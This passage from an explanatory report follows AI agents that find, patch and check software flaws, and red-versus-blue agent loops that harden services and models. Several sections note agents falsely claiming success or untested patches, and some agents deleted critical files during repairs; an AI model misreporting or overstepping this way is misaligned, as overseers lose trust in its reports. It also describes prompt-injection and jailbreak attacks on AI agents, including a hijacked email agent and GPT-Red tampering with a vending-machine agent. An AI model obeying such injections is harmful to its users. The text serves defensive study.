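| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
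| Custom agent with o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Codex CLI with o3-high patched 36 of the 40 flaws (90%) when it received the details, but found only five by itself. In a loop, it could have repaired at most those five (12.5%). The tools around the model also made a large difference, since o3-high patched only 35% of the flaws when run in the custom agent.

The patch scores have a common weakness because each patch was tested against only one exploit and a limited set of health checks. Zhang, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that some passing patches may be incomplete or break other features.

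They also converted the results into dollar values. The agents completed $69,508 worth of patching and $9,700 worth of detection, but these totals combine all eight agents' results, so the same bounty can count several times. No agent completed more than $14,422 worth of patching, which is less than half the largest single bounty, so apparently none fixed the most valuable flaw.

These scores are now old, and nobody seems to have published any for the models of late 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page covers ten agents and gives results for 28% of the possible agent and task combinations. Other tests have copied the three-part arrangement. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* describes one for smart contracts, programs that control assets on a blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on its exploitation tasks, up from 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier.

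More recent models do far better on separate tasks. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) has 60 tasks that require a proof of a flaw and 56 that require a patch. On 5 November the leading model, Wonder, scored 80.36% overall. But the patching tasks supply a proof, so if the two types of task count equally, a model that failed every proof task could score 41% by patching 46 of the 56 flaws. GPT-6 Astra's 41.07% fits that pattern, although other combinations would give the same score. Vals AI counts refusals to do security work as failures, which may explain some of the low scores.

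### Linked stages in practice

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested the stages as a chain, using 920 past flaws from 139 open-source projects. In one version, the agent receives a proof and a crash report and only has to write a patch. In the other, it has to find a flaw, prove it and patch it, and the patch counts only if the proof is valid. In both versions, an agent that fails at any step can retry until it has used $10 or 90 minutes.

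The results can be used to check the assumption that failures are independent. The last column below is the share of cases with a valid proof multiplied by the success rate for patching alone. The Sonnet 4.5 figures come from an earlier set of 615 flaws.

| Model | Patch only | Valid proof | Proof and passing patch | Expected if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 59.1% |
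| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 33.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Claude Code | 77.4% | 18.1% | 10.6% | 14.0% |

The three newer models did better than multiplication predicts. Once GPT-5.4 had proved a flaw, it produced a passing patch 97% of the time. This is probably because an agent in the linked test could choose its own flaw, and the flaws it could find were easier to fix. GPT-5.4's patch also stopped the proof of the researchers' intended flaw in only 22.2% of cases. Sonnet 4.5 did worse than predicted, perhaps because its $10 budget had to cover both discovery and repair.

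The budget affected the results about as much as the choice of model did. Without the $10 limit, Opus 4.6 completed 62.6% of cases instead of 37.9%, nearly matching GPT-5.4's result under the limit. A score for a complete loop therefore means little unless the cost is reported with it.

A second full run helped much less than assumed in the 95% calculation. Shi and colleagues reran failed cases, giving the agent a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong. This raised the success rate of the older Opus 4.5 from 34.1% to 41.2%, so about 11% of the failed cases succeeded on the second run. Agents that tried again without guidance usually made similar mistakes.

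CyberGym-E2E meets the requirements for linked stages and budgets, but it doesn't score diagnosis or carry memory from one flaw to the next. It covers only memory errors in C and C++, so it would not include the Lunary flaw. Its final checks are at about level 3. Shi and colleagues found that some passing patches only added a guard at the point of the crash and didn't fix the underlying fault. In some failed runs, the agents claimed success without testing their patches.

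## October 2025 to November 2026: agents that check their own patches

In October 2025, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the start-up AISLE each announced an agent that writes security patches and checks them before passing them on. Agents' patches often pass every automatic check but fail expert review, as many patches for the AI Cyber Challenge flaws did. An agent that could catch these faulty patches itself would leave people far less to review.

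### How CodeMender repairs a flaw

CodeMender, Google DeepMind's agent, starts by looking for the root cause. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) lists the agent's tools, which include a debugger, a code browser, fuzzing and SMT solvers. An SMT solver works out whether any values can satisfy a set of conditions, for example whether any caption length could get past the picture reader's new check.

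In one real case, the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, in which a program runs past the end of a block of memory. The cause was elsewhere in the code, in how the program tracked XML elements while reading a file. CodeMender had to find that fault before it could write the patch, which changed only a few lines. For another flaw, it changed the project's own system for generating C code.

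CodeMender then checks the patch. A language model compares the original code with the modified code and looks for regressions, which are working features that the patch broke. A model can also check whether a rewritten function still does the same job. If the code doesn't compile, a test fails or a model finds a problem, CodeMender revises the patch and tries again. It is meant to pass on only patches that fix the root cause, break nothing and follow the project's style. Google's researchers review every patch before sending it to the project.

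In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Maintainers know their own software, so their acceptance is better evidence than a benchmark score. But Popa and Flynn do not say how many patches CodeMender wrote, or how many its checks and Google's reviewers rejected, so the share that became accepted fixes is unknown. The figure also doesn't show how well the automatic checks work, because people filtered the patches afterwards.

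CodeMender can also protect code with no known flaws. Google used it on libwebp, an image library, to add annotations that make the compiler insert length checks. Attackers had used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones. According to Popa and Flynn, the annotations would have made that flaw unexploitable, along with most other overflows in the annotated code. A malicious image might still crash the program, but that is much less serious than letting an attacker run code.

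In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that OSS-Fuzz sends CodeMender the crash details and source code. CodeMender explores several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch. The patch has to compile, stop the crash and pass the functional tests in an isolated environment. Google's engineers still review the patches, a step Kilian and Ingram call temporary. The integration covers only memory errors in C and C++, and it sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code.

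Google also sells CodeMender to companies. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* says that the commercial version simulates exploits to confirm that flaws are real. Neither of these later accounts updates the total of 72 fixes or gives an acceptance rate.

### AISLE's patches for OpenSSL

AISLE describes its product as a cyber reasoning system, the term DARPA used for its contest machines. In SecurityWeek's *AISLE Emerges From Stealth With AI-Based Reasoning System to Remediate Vulnerabilities*, chief executive Ondrej Vlcek says the system writes a candidate patch, and a "Verifier Agent" then builds an isolated copy of the software with the patch installed and tests it. The system can then push the change to the customer's code repository. Customers choose how much of this happens without a person's approval.

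AISLE's best evidence comes from OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort counts 20 flaws that the company found and OpenSSL fixed in three security releases between September 2025 and April 2026. OpenSSL used AISLE's patches for ten of them, unchanged or with minor edits. Fort is AISLE's chief scientist, but OpenSSL's advisories record who developed each fix, so outsiders can check much of the count.

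It's harder to check how much of the work the AI system did. Fort says the system generated the patches, but the advisories credit AISLE's researchers, who may have edited the patches. Fort also doesn't explain what happened with the other ten flaws. The maintainers may have rejected AISLE's patches, preferred their own or never received any.

OpenSSL's maintainers now also run AISLE's system on proposed changes before releasing them. AISLE has a similar arrangement with curl. The AI company Cohere acquired AISLE in November 2026, and the product is now called Cohere Cyber.

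### How Aardvark became Codex Security

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that reads a whole codebase and writes a threat model, an account of the project's security objectives and design. It then scans each commit, or saved change to the code, for new flaws. When it suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger it in a sandbox. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes a patch, which Aardvark scans and attaches to its report. A person reviews the patch and can apply it with one click.

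Aardvark reads code, writes tests and runs them, but doesn't use fuzzing. OpenAI reported that Aardvark identified 92% of known and deliberately inserted flaws in a set of test codebases, but gave no comparable figure for its patches.

A note dated 6 March 2026 on the same page says that Aardvark is now Codex Security. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* confirms this and describes the same basic sequence of threat model, validation and patch. In the 30 days before that announcement, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. False positives fell by more than half during the trial. OpenAI produced these figures itself and did not publish the false-positive rate, so the drop could still leave many false positives.

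OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gave larger totals in June. Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic process had determined that more than 500,000 others were fixed.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery* reported that Codex Security had "resolved automatically" those 500,000 findings, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. An automatic process can detect that a flaw is gone whether a developer applied the agent's patch, wrote a different one or deleted the feature. About seven-eighths of the combined total depends on this process, and OpenAI gives no error rate for it. The figures show that people use Codex Security on a very large scale, but not how many of its patches are correct.

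OpenAI has since added other ways to use the agent, including an open-source command-line version. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* repeats the June scanning totals and still recommends that people take responsibility for consequential decisions.

### What each check can show

Each check can catch errors that others miss. The table shows six kinds of evidence applied to the hypothetical picture reader, which has room for 200-character captions.

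| Evidence | What a pass establishes | A bad patch that could still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rerunning the proof | The known input no longer causes the failure | One that protects the copying routine but not the thumbnails |
| The project's tests | The tested features still work | One that rejects captions over 100 characters, if the tests use only short ones |
| Fuzzing | No generated input caused a detectable failure in the time allowed | One that drops the last letter of every caption |
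| Comparing old and new behaviour | Both versions give the same output on the inputs tried | One that mishandles captions of exactly 200 characters, if no input has one |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every input the proof covers | One that refuses all pictures, if the property is only that the program never writes outside its memory |
| A model as judge | The model found no fault | Any of these, if the code looks reasonable to the model |

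A system can compare the two versions on thousands of ordinary pictures even if the project has few tests, because the old program supplies the expected answers and nobody has to write them down. But the old program handles overlong captions wrongly, so a correct patch has to change what happens there. It could reject the picture, shorten the caption or set aside more memory. All three would be secure and would show up as differences, so the system still needs to know which one the developers want.

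Formal proof is the strongest evidence because it can cover every input, including ones nobody thought to test. Lbath and colleagues cite an October 2026 report from Anthropic with proofs that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries cannot crash on inputs up to a set size. They grade the evidence for this defence as weak because only the vendor has measured it. They also cite a study that found most failures in verified systems occurred where those systems met unverified code.

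The other difficulty is deciding what to prove. "The program never crashes" is easy to state and applies to almost any software, but "the program displays captions properly" needs a precise definition, which most projects don't have. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which models did badly at writing code together with its specification and proof, although newer models are probably much better.

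A model acting as judge can consider what the developers intended without a formal definition of it, but its verdict doesn't prove that the patch is correct. The judge is most likely to repeat the patching agent's mistake if both run on the same model or start from the same faulty diagnosis.

### How checking errors affect the loop

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 70 are correct. A checker accepts 95% of the correct patches and rejects 80% of the wrong ones:

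correct patches accepted = 70 × 0.95 = 66.5

wrong patches accepted = 30 × 0.20 = 6

share of accepted patches that are wrong = 6 ÷ 72.5 ≈ 8.3%

The checker cut the share of wrong patches from 30% to about 8%, but it also rejected 3.5 correct ones. This result depends heavily on how many patches were correct before checking, so the next table keeps the same checker and changes only that number.

| Correct patches out of 100 | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of accepted patches |
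| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 85.5 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 70 | 66.5 | 6.0 | 8.3% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 10.0 | 17.4% |
| 26 | 24.7 | 14.8 | 37.5% |

A checker that works well on easy flaws can therefore let through a high share of bad patches on difficult ones, even if the checker does not get worse.

Retries make this more serious. Suppose the agent can't fix a particular flaw, but keeps writing patches until the checker accepts one. If the checker has an independent 20% chance of accepting each bad patch, the chance that it accepts one within five attempts is:

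1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

After ten attempts it is 89%.

A second checker with the same error rates would reduce the wrong share in the first example from 8.3% to about 1.9% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first checker's. If it missed exactly the same wrong patches, it would not help. Adding a check that runs the program is therefore probably more useful than having the same model check the patch again.

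An overall accuracy figure isn't enough for these calculations. Mobb, a vendor of automatic security fixes, published a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in June 2026. According to Lbath and colleagues, a model judge agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases. At that rate, the judge would disagree with the human reader on 15 of the 100 patches. If all 15 were wrong patches that the judge accepted, about 18% of the accepted patches would be wrong, but if all 15 were correct patches that it rejected, none of the accepted patches would be wrong. A judge that accepted every patch would agree with the human reader 70% of the time.

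### What benchmarks count as a fix

Lbath and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, fixed 80% of the flaws in PatchEval-Verified, a ByteDance benchmark that uses real vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed between 81% and 84%. This suggests that defenders don't need access to a restricted model to write patches of similar quality, at least for flaws like these.

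A maintainer may not be able to tell from these percentages how many patches are safe to accept. *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026) describes EvoRepair, an agent that stores lessons from earlier repairs and can spend up to $3 or 100 steps on each flaw. As is common in benchmarks, its patches count as fixes if they pass the benchmark's proof and unit tests, so a "fix" here is only a plausible patch.

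*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. Of 319 patches that language models wrote for 64 Java flaws, only 24.8% compiled, stopped the proof and passed the functional tests. Another 51.4% failed on both security and functionality, so the remaining 23.8% must have passed one and failed the other. Al-Maamari calls the 24.8% fully correct, but here too human reviewers might have rejected some of them.

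The gap between 25% and more than 80% probably reflects different models, flaws and opportunities to retry. It also makes it hard to choose a realistic starting figure for the calculation in the last section, because 25% and 80% lead to very different shares of bad patches after checking.

A patch can also create a new flaw that the original proof would not reveal. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, studied patches for SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software issues. Lbath and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a model working alone introduced vulnerabilities. A complete loop therefore needs to retest the old flaw and search the patched code for new ones.

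*EviRepair* (2026) tries to prevent bad patches by checking the diagnosis first. One part of the system investigates the flaw and records its findings in a "Vulnerability Model". An independent reviewer examines the evidence for these findings before another part writes the patch. EviRepair resolved 16.37% more flaws than comparable systems did on average on PatchEval, and 40.33% more on SEC-bench, another repair benchmark. Tests with parts of the system removed supported both the separate diagnosis and the independent review.

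These figures are improvements over other systems, not success rates. EviRepair also makes more model calls, which takes more time and money, and it warns that passing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a patch removes the whole vulnerability or avoids regressions. Reviewing the diagnosis still makes sense, because a reviewer who sees only the finished patch may accept one that fixes the wrong problem.

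### 1Password's study of flawed patches

The largest recent study of this problem is *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, which the password manager company 1Password published in August 2026 and revised in October. It tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six flaws in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. Fixing each one required changes in several files, functions or code paths. The researchers chose recently disclosed flaws so that the models would be unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

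For each flaw, each model wrote 20 patches for each combination of three environments and nine prompts, for 6,480 patches in total. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the root cause or the right fix. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look for the official patch, then classified the other 6,080.

| Result | Share of patches |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed the flaw without unwanted changes | 26.0% |
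| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, introduced a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be complete fixes with no unwanted changes. The share was 31% when the guidance gave a carefully checked, correct diagnosis, and about half that, 15%, when the diagnosis was wrong.

More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were also fragile. In Spring AI, for example, user input could reach a component that evaluated expressions, including dangerous ones. Both models often blocked particular characters in the input, which stopped the known attack but might let a different input through. Replacing the component with a restricted version was the better repair. If clean fixes were fragile as often as the others, no more than about 17% of all the patches were both clean and robust.

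The 6,080 patches cover only six flaws, and the results varied widely between them. 1Password deliberately chose difficult cases, so 26% is a poor estimate for ordinary vulnerabilities. Critics also told 1Password that its cost limits and tool settings may have limited the agents' performance.

The grading is also disputed. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post about the August version, points out that, by the paper's own account, the grading system missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. This is a serious problem for a study of checking, but it doesn't show that the patches were better than reported, because missed defects would normally make bad patches look clean. The true success rate could be lower than 26%. 1Password has released its software and the patches, so other researchers can regrade the patches.

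Anthropic, which makes one of the two models, told 1Password that models' ability to write patches had outpaced the ability to verify them. It recommended that checks run the code instead of just inspecting it, and that human experts do the final review. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* reports that 1Password also wants experienced engineers to review patches before deployment.

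### The cost of review

An attempt in the 1Password study cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including the agent's own checks. At a 26% success rate, a clean patch would cost roughly $8 to $11 in model use. These figures do not include the work of a reviewer, who would have to read about four patches to find a clean one.

Better models don't necessarily reduce the work of reviewing patches. Lbath and colleagues cite a September 2026 post by Endor Labs, a vendor of code-security tools, as a source for the cost of patches. It is called *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. One possible reason is that better models make subtler mistakes. A reviewer can take seconds to reject a patch that deletes half a feature, but may need an afternoon to discover that a patch changes how a program reads unusual expressions. Patches for harder flaws are also longer.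 But reviewers reject fewer patches when the patches are better, so the total work per accepted patch could still fall.

Maintainers accept many AI-written patches. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers merged every fix that the PortGPT agent's developers submitted. PortGPT adapts existing fixes to older versions of the kernel, which is easier than writing a new one because someone has already decided on the correct change. Maintainers also merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, a programme in which security researchers use OpenAI's models and review the patches before maintainers see them.

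### When patching and checking reached each level

Lbath and colleagues date each advance and classify it by autonomy level and correctness, which is either capable (C1) or expert (C2). The table gives the earliest date for any system, including those available only to their developers.

| Level | Patching | Patch validation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A2, capable: performs steps that a person specifies | January 2024 | January 2024 |
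| A2, expert | August 2024 on a developer's own report, June 2025 with checkable evidence | August 2024 on developers' own reports |
| A3, capable: plans the task but needs some help | November 2024, on a benchmark only | June 2025 |
| A4, capable: completes a given task alone | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| A4, expert | September 2026 | September 2026 |

Discovery reached A4 in June 2025 and expert correctness at that level in August 2025. Patching reached A4 in October 2025 and took another 13 months to reach expert correctness. Lbath and colleagues think this delay is probably due to how rarely anyone reports patch correctness, so expert-level systems may have existed earlier without published figures.

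Open-weight models are further behind, or at least there is less evidence of what they can do. Lbath and colleagues infer, partly from DeepSeek's score on PatchEval-Verified, that open-weight models reached A4 for patching in August 2026. These models reached A4 for patch validation on a benchmark in October 2026, when EviRepair's reviewer ran on another DeepSeek model. On real software, their best result for validation is still A3.

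The evidence is considerably better for discovery than for patching or patch validation. Independent firms have confirmed large numbers of AI-found flaws. The best patching results include details that others can check, but no independent party has confirmed them. For patch validation, most of the evidence is developers' descriptions of their own systems, which is why Lbath and colleagues call remediation the least measured part of the field.

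The October 2025 date for patch validation rests on Google's account of CodeMender and AISLE's account of its Verifier Agent. Neither company published the share of bad patches that its system caught. If Lbath and colleagues exclude results without checkable details, patch validation doesn't reach A4 until September 2026, with OpenAI's Defense Factory. Even then, the evidence is a low rollback rate for patches the system accepted, which doesn't account for correct patches it rejected.

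## 2025 and 2026: attack and defence agents working on the same live system

When a red agent attacks a running system, such as a web service, a company network or an AI assistant, the blue agent has to repair the system and keep it usable. The blue agent may change the code, a setting or a detection rule, and the red agent then repeats the attack. In a loop that repairs source code, some bad patches are acceptable because nobody depends on the test copy.

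The defending system in *BlueSTAR* (2026) can make quick, blunt repairs, such as revoking a certificate, deleting a user account, ending a session or isolating a machine from the network. A mistaken action can lock out a legitimate user. Fixed detectors act first, each responding to a single unambiguous event, and a language model then chooses any further actions.

Retests are also harder to interpret on a live system than on source code. If the attack fails the second time, the repair may have worked, but the service may also have crashed, or the first attack may have changed the system so that the second would have failed even without the repair.

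*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) matched AI agents against each other in 23 contests in which they attacked and defended services at the same time. The agents patched flaws more often than they broke in. But when a patch counted only if the service stayed available, the difference was no longer significant. At least part of the defenders' apparent lead therefore came from patches that broke the service. However, 23 contests are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either side.

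### RvB: repairing a web service between attacks

*RvB*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested the cycle on a pharmacy management program with ten known vulnerabilities. The program ran as a web service in an isolated container.

The researchers did not retrain either agent's model, and both agents started each round with no memory of the last one. Only the service carried over, with all its earlier patches. In each round, the red agent recorded the vulnerable file, the faulty code and the root cause in its attack log. After the blue agent's repair, the red agent attacked the patched service without seeing the blue agent's reasoning. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the number of vulnerabilities had stayed the same for three rounds.

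The main measure was the share of flaws for which the attack failed and the service still worked. RvB reached 80% in the third round and 90% in the fifth. The baseline, a group of agents that cooperated on repairs without a red agent's reports, did better at first. RvB overtook it in the third round, even though the baseline's score pooled its results from all five rounds.

In up to 60% of the baseline's cases, the attack failed but the service no longer worked, sometimes because the agents had deleted critical files. RvB had no such cases. It also used 18% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process, because the blue agent searched less.

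These percentages come from only ten flaws, so 90% means nine. Some of the nine may not have needed a repair to count as defended. The scoring formula counts a flaw as defended whenever the attack fails and the service works, so if the researchers tested with the red agent's own attacks, they would have counted the flaws it could not exploit as successes. The red agent's total of successful exploits rose from five to seven, so it may never have exploited the other three flaws.

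The researchers attribute the lack of disruption to the precise attack logs. This is plausible, because the baseline agents had to work out for themselves what to change. But a detailed bug report from a person or a scanner might have helped just as much, so the experiment shows more clearly that good evidence helps than that an attack agent does.

### RvB's guardrail experiment

RvB's second experiment used a small language model chosen for its weak safeguards. The red agent wrote jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model. The blue agent studied the successful ones and added rules to a guardrail, a filter that screens prompts before the model answers them. It also checked each new version of the guardrail on harmless prompts, three for every harmful one.

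Over four rounds, the share of harmful requests that the guardrail stopped rose from 0% to 45%, though the red agent still got past the final version for the other 55%. The agent needed an average of about 11 attempts per successful jailbreak by the end, up from 1.5. Later versions of the guardrail also did better against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and the guardrail rarely blocked harmless prompts. The four rounds would have cost about $11 in model fees.

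The researchers also tried prompts from four public collections that the loop had not used. The share of prompts that the guardrail stopped rose from 96% to 99% on one collection and reached 100% on another. This is weak evidence that the loop improved the guardrail against unfamiliar attacks, because the guardrail already stopped nearly all the prompts in the first collection before the loop began. The same initial guardrail had stopped none of the red agent's attacks, so a fixed list of prompts is evidently a much easier test than an attacker that keeps trying.

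### Amazon's Autonomous Threat Analysis

Amazon's Autonomous Threat Analysis (ATA) applies the cycle to detection rules, which recognise signs of an attack in a system's logs. Amazon built the first version in 48 hours at an internal hackathon in August 2024.

ATA's red agents carry out attack techniques on isolated copies of Amazon's systems that contain no customer data. Its blue agents search the resulting logs to see whether the existing rules detected the attack. If the rules missed it, the blue agents write a new rule or improve an old one, then test it. A person approves any change before it reaches production.

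Because the commands actually run, an agent must support any claim that its attack worked with log entries that include times and machine names. This precaution is sensible because language models sometimes report successes that did not happen. When an attack fails to run, the agents study the error and usually succeed within three more attempts.

In Amazon's main example, the red agents successfully ran 37 variations of a common technique for controlling a compromised computer. ATA then generated 64 variants to test one detection rule and wrote a better rule that caught all 64 and made no errors on one hour of production logs. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon details internal ATA cybersecurity automation system* (2025), which drew on a report in Wired, described the proposed detections as 100% effective.

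That description overstates the results. ATA generated all 64 variants itself, so testing against them shows little about what an attacker with different ideas could get past the rule. An hour is also a short test for false alarms, since a rule that raises one a day, at a random time, has about a 96% chance of raising none in an hour.

Amazon says that ATA cuts the work from weeks to about four hours, a 96% reduction, which implies that it takes around 100 hours by hand. SiliconANGLE also reports that Amazon plans to use ATA during real incidents, and that ATA can test more than 200 hacking methods in 90 minutes, a figure missing from Amazon's own account. Amazon does not say how many proposed rules its staff rejected, which would help show how much the human check still matters.

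### Loops that harden AI models and assistants

When the target is an AI model, the blue side can retrain the model or the filters around it. Park, Kim and colleagues proposed a loop that does this, called AutoPT, in *Toward an Autonomous Purple Teaming Framework for Security and Safety* in December 2025, as part of a South Korean national project. In their design, a red module searches for jailbreaks and converts each weakness into a numerical description. A blue module uses these descriptions to retrain its filters, and the red module then attacks the retrained filters.

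AutoPT has only two preliminary case studies, and they address different problems. The red study draws on earlier work by Park and colleagues, in which a search tool jailbroke open-weight models up to 95% of the time with about half the queries of an older tool. The blue study describes a way to detect whether someone has tampered with a model, which would not stop a jailbreak. Park and colleagues have not yet shown the blue module repairing anything that the red module found.

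OpenAI already had a working cycle by then. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects the Atlas web browser's agent, which can read pages and act on the user's behalf. Any web page or email the agent reads can contain an injection.

The cycle has four steps:

1. An attacking model proposes an injection and tries it on a simulated copy of the browser agent.
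2. It reads a record of what the agent thought and did, revises the attack and tries again. OpenAI trains the attacking model to get better at this through reinforcement learning, which rewards success.
3. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent to ignore the injections, concentrating on those that currently work.
4. OpenAI releases the new version and uses the attack records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

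In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI found this attack internally, and by December 2025 it had released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users. But it published no success rates from before and after the training. It expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully "solved".

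### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger version of this cycle and reported measurements. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against many defending models at once, using about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for this stage of training a main product model.

In each exercise, the attacker may change only a limited piece of outside content, such as one email or search result, and it gets no reward if it breaks the rules. The defender gets a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task, which discourages it from refusing everything. OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

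OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers attacking the same model. Part of this lead probably came from testing attacks on the target first. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without access to the target, and considerably better when it could practise. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

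GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulated version. It changed the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

The next table shows how GPT-5.6 did on attacks that it had not seen in training.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
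| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks stronger than those used in training, and unfamiliar tasks | GPT-Red | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks in the contest scenarios | GPT-Red, with access to GPT-5.6 | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Injections placed directly in the conversation | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded against the Sol version |
| Old attacks from the contest | Human red-teamers | Resisted all of them |

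The first row is the most informative. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded whole sets of tasks from training, including all tasks in which an agent writes code. Some of what GPT-5.6 learned carried over to these cases, but nearly half the attacks still worked on the hardest of them.

The human attacks are a weaker test than the perfect result suggests. People wrote them in 2025 for older models, and OpenAI replayed them against GPT-5.6. Nobody rewrote an attack after it failed, which is the first thing a real attacker would do. The other three rows all depend on GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on.

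OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become safer merely by doing less. It found no loss of normal abilities and no sign that the model had started refusing legitimate requests by default.

### Learning one attacker's habits

A defender in such a loop can do very well by learning the habits of the one attacker it faces, and an attacker can become too specialised against one defender in the same way. In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained only the attacker, it became good mainly at beating the defender it had trained against. Training against many defenders with different strengths helped, because the attacker had to look for each one's weaknesses. In one run with nine defenders, an attack that worked on one did not always work on the others.

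*Peer Pressure* (2026) trains some agents to hide flaws in code and others to detect them. It reports that with only one agent on each side, both settle on one strategy and stop learning. The defender's training score keeps rising anyway, so an operator watching that score would think the loop was still working. The paper instead trains a population of agents on each side and regularly replaces the weakest. It measures progress against earlier opponents and an outside attacker that takes no part in the training.

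*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measures the narrowing. Over the first six rounds, one style of attack grew from 16% to 56% of the attack examples used to train the defender. In the last five of the twelve rounds, the defender had perfect accuracy on its most recent training examples, yet near the end of the run, 57% to 65% of the attacker's training attacks still succeeded. Perfect accuracy on those examples clearly did not mean the defender was secure. Each round of defender training was short, so longer training might have produced a better defender.

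*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) proposes detecting the problem by measuring how varied an attacker's attempts at the same goal are, compared with those of the same model before training. An operator could track this alongside the success rate and treat a sharp fall in variety as a warning.

Defenders trained alongside one attacker can still fail against a new one. *DARWIN* (2026) tested its own attacker on released defenders that other researchers had trained alongside attackers. The defenders remained vulnerable when the attacker had up to 60 queries per attempt. *CoDeL* (2026), a method for defending agents against prompt injection, tries to choose better training examples. Its attacker looks especially for breaches that the defender notices too late, rather than collecting every successful attack.

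Many published evaluations would not reveal that a defender fails against new attackers, because they use a fixed attack strategy. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations do this, and that defences typically do worse when the attacker can adapt. Most evaluations also don't report false alarms. The survey gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but is unusable because it also blocks 40% of legitimate activity.

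### When both agents have the same blind spots

In RvB's web-service experiment, the red and blue agents both ran on Gemini 3.0 Flash. If the model does not recognise some kind of flaw, the red agent will not attack it and the blue agent will not repair it, so the loop would report success while the flaw remained.

Suppose a service has 100 weaknesses. The red agent finds 70 and the blue agent repairs them, so the red agent's later attacks all fail and the defence scores 100%, even though 30 weaknesses remain. A second attacker that also finds 70% of weaknesses would find about 21 of those 30 if the weaknesses it misses are unrelated to the ones the first attacker misses, and none if both miss the same ones.

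RvB did not try a different model in either role, so it cannot show how large this effect was. Its guardrail experiment did use different models for attack and defence, but the model that wrote the jailbreaks also judged whether they had worked, so it could have repeated its own errors when scoring them.

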